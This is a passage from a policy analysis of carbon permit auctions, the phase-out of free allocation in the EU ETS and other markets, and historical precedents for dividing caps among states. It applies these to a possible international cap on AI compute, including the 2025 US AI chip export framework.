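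The bigger change is in who buys the permits. Power companies and their affiliates bought 85% of the permits in the first 11 auctions, according to Business NH Magazine's *11th RGGI auction delivers millions to participating states*, but only 58% in June 2026. Investors bought most of the rest. Caiazza objects in *The RGGI Dilemma* that if an investor buys a permit for $20 and resells it for $40, customers may pay for the $40 permit while the state has only $20 to spend on their behalf. He is right about the gap, but investors also lose money when prices fall, and they supply permits to power companies between auctions. A government that sold smaller amounts more often would collect more of any price rise, because it would sell more of its permits after the rise.

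RGGI has held its auctions in favourable conditions, since the largest company accounts for only 17% of expected demand for permits and firms can resell what they buy. If permits trade freely, a rich firm has little reason to bid €80 for a permit it could buy for €70 the next day. Wealth matters more if the firm wants to keep permits away from its rivals, or if those rivals cannot borrow. Limits on purchases and holdings make it harder to keep permits from rivals, but they don't help firms that cannot borrow. Both problems would be more serious in an auction of compute permits with only a few large bidders.

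### Where the money goes

The EU's auctions raised €38.8 billion in 2024 and, by the Commission's count, more than €270 billion since 2013. Most of it goes to national governments, which reported spending it as follows in 2023:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Energy supply, grids and storage | 43% |
| Public transport and mobility | 23% |
| Social support and help for affected regions and workers | 12% |
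| Energy efficiency, heating and cooling in buildings | 10% |
| Cutting emissions in industry | 3% |
| Other | 9% |

Industry gets back more than the 3%. The EU sells some permits to pay for two funds. The Innovation Fund, worth about €40 billion up to 2030, gives grants for new low-carbon technology, much of it industrial. The Modernisation Fund, worth about €56 billion over 2021–30, pays for energy projects in lower-income member states. Governments may also compensate industries that use a lot of electricity for the carbon cost in their bills, but should spend no more than a quarter of their auction revenue on this. Industry has also received free permits worth about €255 billion since 2013.

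Californian utilities have given about 79% of their consignment money to households, 7% to industrial customers and 6% to small businesses. Most customers of investor-owned utilities get a bill credit of $100–160 a year. The California Senate's briefing says that, anecdotally, many of them do not know about the credit or where it comes from. An unnoticed rebate still makes people better off, but it does little to build support for the carbon price.

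In Virginia, state law sends 45% of the auction money to customers' bills and the rest to flood protection and energy efficiency. WTVR's *Tracking Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* quotes a state energy official who expects the credit to be larger than the charge it offsets. This is doubtful for customers as a whole. The state's share of the September auction was $259 million, so about $117 million goes to bills, while Dominion Energy, the main utility, expects to spend roughly $120 million on permits in an average quarter. Households could still come out ahead if they received most of the credit.

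None of these three markets puts its money mainly into cutting other taxes, the use that economists often favour on efficiency grounds.

### The cash burden

A firm that buys permits early to protect itself against a price rise needs the money before its customers have paid. RGGI also requires a financial guarantee, a week before the auction, for the most a bidder could owe. For example, a firm that bids for 17,000 permits at $8.00 and another 50,000 at $7.50 could owe 67,000 × $7.50, or $502,500, if both bids win, so it must guarantee that amount. Firms that provide the guarantee in cash get the unused part back two weeks after the auction, without interest. They can instead provide a bond or a bank's letter of credit, which ties up less money but requires a bank that trusts them.

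RGGI reduces the burden by letting power stations surrender permits for only half their emissions after each of the first two years of a three-year period, and for the rest at the end. Firms can also fix a price in the futures market and pay when they receive the permits.

Dominion expects to buy 51 million permits between July 2026 and the end of 2028 for about $1.2 billion. It had to start buying in September, but its proposed charge to customers would not begin until the following March. *Virginia's Broken Affordability Promise As A Result of RGGI* (Caiazza, 2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group Appalachian Voices that financing could add as much as $17 million, or about 1.4% of the cost. Price is a much larger risk. Dominion's forecast works out at about $24 a permit, and at September's price of $37.65 the same permits would cost $1.9 billion. Dominion can pass such costs on to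 customers with its regulator's approval, but a small firm in a competitive industry may not be able to.

### When governments depend on the revenue

Auction revenue rises and falls with the permit price. California's permits sold for $41.76 in February 2024 and $29.27 a year later. The state spends its share on public transport, affordable housing and other programmes. KALW quotes a campaigner who thinks the price would have to exceed $40 to make up for revenue the state may lose under recent changes to the scheme.

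Revenue will also shrink if the policy succeeds. RGGI's cap, excluding Virginia, is due to fall from 69.8 million permits in 2027 to 9.0 million in 2037. The price would have to rise nearly eightfold for the states to earn as much in 2037 as in 2027. A government that relies on the money may be tempted to sell extra permits or to set the cap to suit its budget.

A reserve price limits how far the auction price can fall in any one year, though the government may then sell fewer permits. Earmarking the revenue for climate projects, as the EU does, restricts how governments can spend it but does not make it steadier. The revenue is best suited to uses whose cost falls with it. If the permit price halves, a household's carbon credit halves, but so does the extra cost that permits add to its electricity bill. The cost of a bus service funded from the same auction would not fall, because it would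 still need as many drivers.

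## Moving from free permits to sold ones

Economists recommended selling permits long before any government capped carbon, yet nearly every large carbon market has started by giving most of them away. The European Commission's Green Paper of March 2000, the discussion document that led to the EU ETS, described auctioning as technically preferable. The 2003 directive instead required governments to give away at least 95% of their permits in 2005–07 and at least 90% in 2008–12, and it did not require them to sell any.

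### Why governments start by giving permits away

A carbon cap imposes large costs on a few thousand plants and gives everyone else a small benefit. A power company that expects to spend €100 million a year on permits will hire lobbyists, while few citizens will write a letter about their small share of a better climate. The government can win the company over by giving it free permits, which can be worth far more than the emissions cuts cost. The Commission had proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992, but industry fought it, and the member states, which have to agree unanimously on taxes, never adopted it.

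Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee studied an American version of the bargain in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998). Acid rain bills had failed in Congress throughout the 1980s, partly because the cost would have fallen on a few Midwestern states that burned high-sulphur coal. The 1990 law that created the sulphur dioxide market gave power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio 200,000 extra permits a year for 1995–99. It also set aside 3.5 million permits for companies that cut their emissions early, mainly by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke and so let the companies keep buying coal from local mines.

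Joskow and Schmalensee then compared the permits that companies were to get from 2000 onward with what simpler formulas would have given them. The dirtiest states had not done especially well. The allocation looked to them more like a deal that a broad majority could accept than a reward for the strongest lobby.

The EPA auctioned the 2.8% of sulphur permits that it held back, but it returned the money to the companies whose permits it had withheld. No part of the government stood to gain from larger sales, and Congress never arranged to sell the rest of the permits.

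A lack of data also pushed governments towards free permits, because they had no way to tell which firms the cap would hurt. Economists later calculated that a small share of the permits could have compensated whole industries, but in 2004 ministers had little evidence beyond the firms' own claims. Benchmarks need output figures for every plant, and the lack of those figures explains why the EU used past emissions instead, but not why it gave permits away, since an auction needs even less data.

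Governments also had an incentive to match one another, because a country that charged its steelworks for permits while its neighbours gave them away would have put its own industry at a disadvantage. Only four states auctioned any permits in the first phase, and only Denmark auctioned the full 5% allowed.

### How the power companies lost their free permits

The windfalls that generators earned by charging customers for permits they had received for free soon became a political problem. In 2006 Spain's government decided to deduct the value of the free permits from what it let generators earn. That December the German competition authority warned the power company RWE that charging industrial customers the full value of its free permits abused its market position. RWE settled the case in 2007 by promising to auction some of its electricity to industrial customers.

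Governments could sell up to 10% of their permits in the second phase, and on average they sold about 3%. Germany sold roughly 9% and Britain 7%. Both took these permits from the power companies' share and did not reduce manufacturers' free permits. The EU did the same five years later.

The Commission gained influence in the same period. When member states submitted their plans for 2008–12, it cut the total number of permits they had asked for by about a tenth. The first phase's price collapse had embarrassed the governments, and most accepted the cuts. Poland and Estonia sued, and in September 2009 an EU court ruled that the Commission had overstepped its powers. By then the EU had decided to replace national plans with a common cap from 2013, so the Commission would no longer need to police them.

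The Commission proposed the new rules in January 2008, governments and the Parliament agreed on them that December, and they became law as Directive 2009/29/EC. From 2013 most power stations would get no free permits for generating electricity. Industries at little risk of moving abroad would gradually lose their free permits, with the aim of reaching zero in 2027, while industries at risk would keep their full benchmark amount.

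### Four explanations for the reform

One explanation is that governments learned from experience. They had seen that generators charged customers for permits they had received for free, that national plans were too generous and that countries treated similar plants differently. The reform fits this explanation well, because power companies, whose windfalls were the best documented, lost their free permits. Where generators already charged customers the full value of a permit, making them buy it would not raise electricity prices further, so the main losers were shareholders.

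Industry's success looks more like the result of lobbying than of learning. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, Chancellor Angela Merkel said she would not accept climate rules that endangered German jobs or investment. The final deal included the carbon cost and trade tests that put most industrial emissions on the protected list. The Commission lacked good evidence on how far manufacturers could pass on their costs, and manufacturers benefited from that uncertainty.

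Lobbying explains less about electricity, because the power industry could not easily unite against full auctioning. Companies that burned mostly coal stood to lose from it, but those with many nuclear plants would still gain from the cap.

Governments also wanted revenue, and the Commission expected auctions to raise tens of billions of euros a year by 2020. But revenue was probably not their main motive, since they had not sold the full 10% of permits that the law already allowed. More likely, no government wanted to charge its own companies alone, and a common rule meant that none had to. The EU also won votes through how it divided the proceeds. It grandfathered 88% of the permits for auction to governments, dividing them according to past emissions. Another 10% went to lower-income states, and the last 2% went to states that had cut their emissions early, nearly all of them in eastern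 Europe.

The last explanation is that campaigners presented the atmosphere as public property, which companies should pay to use. In *Reclaiming the Atmospheric Commons* (2016), Leigh Raymond argues that this is why the north-eastern US states sold nearly all their permits in RGGI. The idea probably helped in Europe too, where the principle that polluters should pay had been in the EU treaties since 1987. But the principle was already there when governments chose free permits in 2003, so it cannot account for the change by itself. It also applies to steelworks as much as to power stations. The windfalls may have given people a reason to insist on a principle they already held.

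### The exemption for ten newer member states

Poland and other states that relied on coal resisted full auctioning, and the final deal let ten of the newer members keep giving their power stations some free permits. EUbusiness' *Temporary free allocation of emission allowances for power plants beyond 2012* (2012) reproduces the Commission's guide to the exemption. States asked for it mainly to avoid sharp rises in household electricity prices. That worry was more reasonable where governments controlled tariffs and companies had not yet charged customers for their free permits.

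A state qualified if its grid was poorly connected to the main European network, or if a single fossil fuel produced more than 30% of its electricity and its income per head was at most half the EU average. The free permits could cover up to 70% of the relevant emissions in 2013 and had to fall to zero by 2020. All ten states except Latvia and Malta applied.

The EU deducted the free permits given under this exemption from the number that each government could auction, so the government gave up its own revenue. Companies had to invest at least the value of the permits in modernising electricity generation, under a national plan that the Commission checked, or repay the money.

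The plans let companies modernise their existing plants, so much of the money went into coal. The European Court of Auditors found in 2020 that the power sectors of the eight states had cut their carbon intensity much more slowly than those elsewhere. Poorer countries with a lot of coal might have been slower anyway, but the investment rule did little to speed them up.

The exemption did not end on time either, because a 2018 reform allowed it to continue after 2020. Only Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania chose to use the extension. Other eligible states put permits into the Modernisation Fund instead, which kept the money for the same countries but no longer tied it to companies that had polluted in the past.

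### Trading free permits for a border charge

For industry, the EU needed a different kind of protection before it could start selling permits. It chose CBAM, the charge on the carbon in imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge follows the EU auction price, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad.

If European producers kept all their free permits while importers paid in full, the EU would be protecting its producers twice, and trading partners could object under world trade rules. So the EU reduces free permits and raises the border charge at the same pace. In the December 2022 negotiations, one side proposed ending free permits in 2032 and the other in 2036, and according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, they settled on the midpoint, 2034.

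This table applies the schedule to the cement company from the earlier example, which emits 0.80 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. It assumes a benchmark of 0.766 and a permit price of €70 throughout.

| Year | Cut in free permits | Permit cost per tonne of clinker |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5% | €3.72 |
| 2027 | 5% | €5.06 |
| 2028 | 10% | €7.74 |
| 2029 | 22.5% | €14.44 |
| 2030 | 48.5% | €28.39 |
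| 2031 | 61% | €35.09 |
| 2032 | 73.5% | €41.79 |
| 2033 | 86% | €48.49 |
| 2034 | 100% | €56.00 |

(Agence Europe's report gave 84% for 2033, but the directive has 86%.)

The company's cost rises by about €4 per tonne between 2026 and 2028 and by more than €20 between 2028 and 2030. The schedule gave firms time to prepare and let the border charge start small. It also meant that the largest increases would come under the successors of the politicians who agreed to it in 2022.

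CBAM does not help a European company sell abroad. If the cement company exports a tonne of clinker in 2034, it will have paid €56 for permits that a competitor outside Europe may not need, and the EU will not refund it. Importers could avoid the charge by bringing in finished goods made of steel instead of the steel itself. *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Shah and Meijer, 2026) reports a provisional deal of 1 December 2026 that would extend the charge to 417 such goods from 2028. The deal would also create a procedure for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", which industries could lobby for too.

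### The Commission's proposal of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, in the first year of the phase-out, the Commission proposed to slow it down. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) sets out the main changes:

| | Current law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Last free permits for CBAM industries | Gone by 2034 | Gone by 2038 |
| Yearly cut in the cap after 2030 | 4.4% of the baseline | 3.7% in 2031–35, then 1.7% |
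| Investment required for free permits | Energy-saving measures, and climate plans for the dirtiest plants | Equal to the full value of the free permits |
| National auction revenue reserved for cutting emissions in ETS industries | No fixed share | 50% |

The border charge would automatically start more slowly as a result. From 2028, CBAM industries would also get back 15% of the free permits they are due to lose, according to the law firm Chatham Partners. Other industries at risk would keep free permits for up to 100% of their benchmark amount. Chatham Partners gives 2040 as the end date for these industries, while another law firm, Linklaters, gives 2038.

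At the present rate, the cap would reach zero around 2040. By rough arithmetic, the proposed rates would leave about 300 million permits that year, a quarter of the 2026 cap. The Commission argues that a cap of zero would go further than the EU's climate law requires. It also counts on buying emissions cuts in other countries from 2036. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the yearly cut to the cap would be 2.7% instead of 1.7% if good enough credits from those countries are not available.

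The investment condition is the most original part. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, said in Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) that "free allocation does not mean free cash." From 2031, a company would have to submit an independently verified plan to invest in cutting emissions within the EU. Once the authorities approved the plan, the company would get 80% of its free permits for a five-year period. It would get the other 20% at the end if it had made the investments and significantly reduced its emissions. A company that moved the activity outside the EU would have to return permits.

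Whether the condition would work depends on the penalty for breaking it. A company might be due 500,000 free permits over five years, worth €40 million at €80 each. It would get 400,000 at the start and the other 100,000, worth €8 million, only if it invested €40 million. If its best projects would return only 70 cents per euro, investing would lose it €12 million, so it would do better to give up the remaining permits. If they would return 90 cents, it would lose only €4 million, so it would invest. If they would return more than a euro, it would probably have invested anyway. So unless the authorities can also take back the first 80%, the rule would mainly affect projects that are close to profitable. The ten-state exemption had a stronger formal penalty, since companies had to repay the money, but it still paid for a lot of coal.

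The Commission also offered industry about €30 billion for projects in 2028–30, which it would raise by selling 400 million permits. This money would be the first part of a €100 billion Industrial Decarbonisation Bank.

### What industry, governments and campaigners want

Energy-intensive industries want more free permits, with no requirement to invest in return. SteelOrbis' *European energy-intensive industries seek stronger carbon leakage protection under EU ETS* summarises a joint statement in which they argue that free permits exist to stop production from moving abroad. They also want the phase-out of free permits to depend on whether CBAM works, including for exports.

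They also worry about the correction factor, citing Commission estimates that it could reduce free permits by up to 70% by 2040. The cap is shrinking, and a fixed share of fewer permits cannot keep covering the same factories. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes a small buffer already in the law, 3% of all permits, that the EU can use to avoid the cut.

Governments disagree about almost every part of the plan. Italy and Poland told the Commission that the market makes their industries less competitive, while Spain warned that weakening it would punish firms that had invested early, according to Reuters. In the week the plan came out, ten countries, Italy and Poland among them, opposed parts of it, including the investment condition. Diplomats quoted in *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026) saw that condition as the biggest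 source of friction between member states. Sweden, by contrast, supports the investment plans but wants to phase out free permits instead of extending them, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Lättnader föreslås i utsläppshandeln*.

Campaigners object to the extension itself. EEB, a network of environmental groups, argues in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026) that the proposal rewards polluters and undermines businesses that invest in fossil-free production.

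Longer free allocation need not hurt a steelmaker that cuts its emissions, because under benchmarks it keeps its free permits. A cap that falls more slowly probably would hurt it, because a lower permit price makes its investment worth less. Longer free allocation does hurt firms that earn no free permits but whose products compete with steel or cement, such as timber producers, because it keeps their rivals' prices down.

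### Negotiations up to December 2026

The EU moved fastest on the part that gave industry more permits. Governments had been unhappy with the lower benchmarks for 2026–30, and a draft in May softened them at a cost of about €4 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge*). Governments approved the benchmarks in June, after the Commission promised to review its method and provide more free permits (Makuch 2026, *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*). In July the Commission proposed softening the heat and fuel benchmarks, which would give industry another €6 billion of free permits.

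Parliament backed the change on 22 October by 474 votes to 82, and only the Greens and the Left supported a motion to reject it, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*. Parliament and governments still disagreed about 33 million extra permits that industry had not used. Rzeczpospolita's *PE chce więcej darmowych uprawnień ETS* reports that Parliament's environment committee wanted to give a third of them to industry and split the rest between the Modernisation and Innovation Funds. Governments wanted industry to get all of them.

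The provisional deal of 12 November came close to what governments wanted. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* puts the total at about 121 million permits:

- 88 million from the Commission's proposal
- 28 million that the EU had withheld because plants missed conditions such as energy audits
- 5 million for highly exposed industries, with any left over going to the two funds

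A plant that missed a condition still loses its own permits, but industry as a whole gets them back. At €78.58 each, the price on the day of the July proposal, the 121 million permits are worth about €9.5 billion.

The main reform was still under negotiation on 4 December 2026. Energi og Klima's *Ny fase i forhandlingene om klimakvoter* describes a compromise that the Parliament's negotiators from the centre-right, liberal, Green and social democratic groups reached that week. The cap would fall faster than the Commission proposed, industry would get 225 million more free permits, and the investment condition would be milder. If the extra permits come from within the cap, fewer would be left to sell, so part of the compromise would come out of auction revenue. Sixty centre-right members from France, Italy, Spain and Poland rejected it as a threat to industry. The environment committee planned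 to vote on 7 December.

Ireland, which chaired the talks between governments, had suggested exempting companies that get fewer than 20,000 free permits a year, about 30% of the total, from the investment condition. Its draft of 29 November left ministers to decide when industry must reach zero emissions at a meeting starting on 11 December, according to European Pravda's *У ЄС планують у грудні досягти згоди щодо викидів вуглецю* (2026).

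Part of the dispute concerned a separate carbon market for heating and road fuel, due to start in 2028. Poland wanted to delay it until 2030 or make it voluntary. In RMF FM's *Szykuje się gigantyczny spór o ETS2*, a Polish deputy minister claimed to have enough allies to block a deal and said nobody was satisfied so far. The ten countries that asked to reopen the issue have about 35% of the EU's population, almost exactly the share needed to block a law, so they could lose that ability if one of them dropped out. Ireland hoped for an agreement among governments in December and a final one with the Parliament in early 2027.

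### Korea and Japan

South Korea's market opened in 2015 with every permit free. The government planned to sell 3% to eligible firms in 2018–20 and 10% in 2021–25, but industries at risk of leakage kept all their free permits, so it sold a much smaller share of the whole cap. The permit price fell from around 40,000 won in early 2020 to below 10,000 won in 2023, which left firms little reason to cut emissions.

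Korea's plan for 2026–30 raises the share of their permits that power companies must buy from 15% in 2026 to 50% in 2030. Other firms without leakage protection must buy 15%, and most of heavy industry still pays nothing. As in Europe, the government started with the power sector. But one state-controlled company sells nearly all of Korea's electricity, at tariffs that the government influences, so generators had less chance to earn the windfalls that angered Europeans. Selling permits may therefore raise electricity bills in Korea, which it mostly did not do in Germany, and the rise to 50% will test the policy more than the earlier steps did.

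Japan started a voluntary scheme in 2023 and made it compulsory in April 2026 for companies that emit at least 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year directly. They get free permits, based either on benchmarks or on a reduction from their own past emissions. Power companies will have to start buying some of their permits at auction in the 2033 financial year.

Unlike the EU at the start, Japan is borrowing against future permit sales. It is raising 20 trillion yen over ten years to support green investment and plans to repay the bonds by 2050 from a fossil fuel levy and the permit auctions. A later government that cancelled the auctions would have to find the money elsewhere. But companies get much of the benefit before they pay, and could still lobby for a delay in 2032.

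### Why some end dates held

| Who was to lose free permits | Decision | Planned end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most EU power stations | 2009 | 2013 | Kept |
| Power stations in the exempted states | 2009 | 2020 | Extended in three states |
| EU industries at low risk of leakage | 2009 | 2027 | Moved to 2030 |
| Airlines in the EU ETS | 2023 | 2026 | Kept, apart from permits that reward cleaner fuels |
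| CBAM industries | 2023 | 2034 | Commission proposes 2038 |

The two deadlines that held were for businesses that cannot easily leave. A German power station cannot serve its customers from Asia, and an airline flying from Paris to Rome pays the same carbon price as its competitors on that route. This does not explain why low-risk industries got a three-year extension, since by the EU's own test they also faced little danger from abroad. But they produce only a few percent of industrial emissions, so the extension was a small concession in a larger deal.

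The speed of the change also seems to have mattered. Most power stations lost all their free permits for electricity on one day, and airlines lost theirs over three years. Both changes were complete before the EU next rewrote the law. CBAM industries had lost only 2.5% of their free permits when the Commission proposed the extension, so they still had nearly all of them to defend.

Power companies also lost their free permits at a convenient time, when prices were low. A company that had to buy a million permits a year in 2013–17 paid less than €10 million a year. At nearly €80 a permit, the same loss would cost a steelmaker nearly €80 million a year. A high price raises the revenue from selling permits, but it also raises how much firms will spend to keep getting them free.

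The two changes also differ in who receives the money. When power stations began to buy their permits, national governments received most of the proceeds, which they would have lost by reversing the change. The permits that CBAM industries lose go to the EU's Innovation Fund instead. This helps industry as a whole but gives national governments less reason to defend the 2034 date.

Once firms have seen one end date for free permits move, they have less reason to believe the next. A cement company that expects free permits to last beyond 2038 can put off buying an expensive new kiln, and by 2037 it will have a stronger case that it isn't ready to pay for permits. A regulator could try to make the date more credible by putting larger cuts in the early years, though the 2022 deal might not have passed on those terms.

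## Dividing a cap among states

Governments would have to divide a worldwide cap on compute twice, first among states and then among the firms in each state. The first division is harder because no authority can impose a formula on sovereign states, and a state that dislikes its share can refuse to sign. Even so, governments have agreed on national shares of greenhouse gases, refrigerants and battleships. They usually started from past use and gave something extra to countries that might otherwise have stayed out.

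### Kyoto and the emissions of 1990

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialised countries in 2008–12. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. A country's permits for the five years came to:

base-year emissions × target × 5

The Kyoto Protocol set targets as percentages of emissions in a base year, which was 1990 for most countries, though some formerly communist ones chose an earlier year. The target was 92% for the EU, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan, 100% for Russia and Ukraine, and 108% for Australia. Governments bargained over these percentages, so a country's share depended on both its past emissions and how hard it had bargained. Countries could sell one another the permits they did not need.

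Much of the Soviet heavy industry that Russia and Ukraine had in 1990 closed over the next few years, and by the 1997 Kyoto talks Russia's emissions had already fallen by about a third. Its Kyoto target still entitled it to emit at the full 1990 level. Russia received 16.6 billion permits and Ukraine 4.6 billion. In 2012 the market analysts Point Carbon estimated that about 5.8 billion of Russia's permits (35%) and 2.6 billion of Ukraine's (57%) would go unused. They estimated the surplus across all countries at about 13 billion tonnes, nearly three years of EU emissions.

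A country that bought these permits could emit more without anyone else emitting less, so critics called them "hot air". Few governments wanted them. Japan bought some from Ukraine and the Czech Republic in 2009, on condition that the sellers spend the money on cutting emissions. In 2012 governments restricted the use of leftover permits after that year, and the EU, Japan and several others promised not to buy any. Governments also agreed to cancel any new permits that exceeded a country's average emissions in 2008–10, which stopped the old baseline from creating a second surplus.

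Using 1990 as the base year kept governments from raising emissions to earn a larger share, since the year had already passed. But it also based permits on an economy that no longer existed. Negotiators had reasons to accept this. The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 CO2 emissions had ratified it. The United States, with 36%, rejected it in 2001, and the others could not reach 55% without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The surplus probably also helped persuade Russia to ratify.

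### How the EU shared its target

The EU's 15 members at the time had a joint Kyoto target of 8% below 1990, which they divided among themselves in 1998:

| Member state | Change allowed from base year |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −28% |
| Germany | −21% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% |
| France | 0% |
| Spain | +15% |
| Greece | +25% |
| Portugal | +27% |

The members started from an analysis by researchers at Utrecht University, who split each country's emissions into electricity, heavy industry, and everything else, such as heating and transport, and applied a different rule to each. For heating and transport, the rule moved countries towards equal emissions per person. Ministers then bargained over the results.

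The poorest members were allowed the largest increases, but the targets did not depend only on wealth. France's target was no change in emissions, because it already got most of its electricity from nuclear plants and had few cheap cuts left. Germany could accept a large cut because much of East German industry had closed, and Britain could because its power companies were switching from coal to gas.

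Redistribution narrowed but did not close the gap in emissions per person between rich and poor members. In the base year, Germany emitted about 1,232 million tonnes, or 15.5 tonnes per person, and Portugal about 60 million, or 6 per person. Their targets allowed Germany about 12 tonnes per person and Portugal about 7. For emissions outside the carbon market, the EU later based targets more directly on income per person. Its 2020 targets ranged from a 20% cut for the richest members to a 20% increase for Bulgaria.

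EU members already shared a court, a budget and a parliament, so a government that accepted a harsh target could expect favours on other matters. Two rival powers negotiating over compute would have much less reason to expect such favours.

### Later dates and a fund for refrigerants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its limits apply to a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. For industrialised countries, the baseline was their 1986 consumption. They first had to freeze consumption at that level and, after later amendments, end it by 1996.

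Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got about ten more years to phase them out. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. They had to freeze consumption at the baseline in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. A country of 50 million people could have a baseline of at most 15,000 tonnes, so one that averaged 20,000 tonnes a year in 1995–97 got 15,000, while one that averaged 10,000 got 10,000.

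The later years gave poor countries room to grow, but also a reason to use more before the limits began. The ceiling per person restricted how much they could gain by doing so. The rule is unusual because it combines past use with population, which negotiators often treat as rival claims.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and rich countries pledged $965 million to the fund for 2024–26. The parties also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

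Chemical companies soon found substitutes for CFCs, so a poor country gave up little by accepting a limit under the Montreal Protocol that fell to zero. A compute agreement would lack this advantage because AI chips have no comparable substitute.

### Battleships in 1922

The nearest precedent among military rivals is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that they stop building, scrap many of their ships and fix their fleets in proportion to "existing strength". The treaty set these limits on battleships and battlecruisers, in tons:

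| | Kept in 1922 | Long-term limit | Limit as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 33% |

Even this simple formula led to a dispute over measurement. Hughes counted ships under construction in proportion to how complete they were, which favoured the United States because it was building many. Japan wanted to count only finished ships and claimed 70% of American tonnage. It settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, and Japan kept a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. Hughes knew how much Japan would concede because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams.

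The treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so the powers competed in cruisers until a second treaty in 1930 limited those too. Many Japanese officers saw the 60% ratio as an insult. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty held back battleship construction for over a decade, but fixed shares became harder to defend as the weaker party grew stronger.

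### Where AI compute is now

Dividing a cap according to states' existing compute would require a count of that compute, and the best public counts are incomplete. Epoch AI helped build a database of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, news reports and other public records. In spring 2025, about 75% of their combined performance was in the United States, 15% in China, roughly 5% in the EU and about 5% in all other countries combined.

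The database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Chinese owners probably disclose less than American ones, so China's true share could be higher. The figures are also more than a year old, and companies have installed many chips since then.

By contrast, Epoch's count of chips by owner attributes only about 5% of the world's leading AI chips to Chinese owners. The share would be higher if Chinese firms owned some of the chips with unknown owners. One figure goes by where a machine is located and the other by who owns it. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. If a Chinese firm rents it, a third method, based on who uses the machines, could count it as Chinese.

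A treaty would have to choose one of these methods. Location is the easiest for inspectors to check, but it would encourage governments to attract foreign data centres before the count. Negotiators would also face Hughes's problem of whether to count partly built facilities.

### The American export caps of 2025

The United States came close to setting national compute quotas in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It controlled exports of advanced AI chips and divided the world into three tiers:

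| Tier | Countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | None |
| 2 | Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100-equivalents each for 2025–27 |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | In effect, no exports |

A tier 2 government could double its cap to about 100,000 chips by signing a security and export control agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

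Companies could also avoid the national caps by meeting security requirements. A cloud company based in a tier 1 country could get general approval if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any single tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil, more than Brazil's whole national cap. Approved companies based in tier 2 countries could each buy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents over two years. The total a country could receive therefore depended heavily on which companies chose to build there.

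The national cap did not depend on population, wealth or past use. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Iceland, with about 400,000. The tiers also divided the EU, with Germany and France in the first and Poland and Portugal in the second.

The reasons for the rule are easier to defend than its formula. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that demand for compute is growing too fast for American firms to build everything at home, but that each new site abroad gives smugglers another chance to divert chips. It adds that companies will choose sites for cheap power and few obstacles rather than for national security.

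The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would burden business and that the second tier would damage relations with dozens of countries. Among the possible replacements, Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured better access for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, a harder line on smuggling to China, and deals in which the United States would use chips as leverage over undecided countries. It saw serious risks in the other options. For example, it warned that if the United States largely dropped controls on countries other than China, smuggling would continue and more of the technology would move to places such as the Gulf states, whose interests differ from America's.

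The United States later chose to promote exports of American AI technology, with rules on which companies may take part. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes chips and compute under this policy as strategic resources that governments can exchange for political and economic alignment.

The rule has a large limitation as a precedent for a treaty because the United States set the caps without giving the countries under them a say. It could do this because it controls much of the technology used to make the chips. Several tier 2 countries cared enough about their position to lobby to move up, but the rule ended before anyone could see whether the caps would hold or whether countries would sign agreements to double theirs.

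### Plan A and national caps on growth

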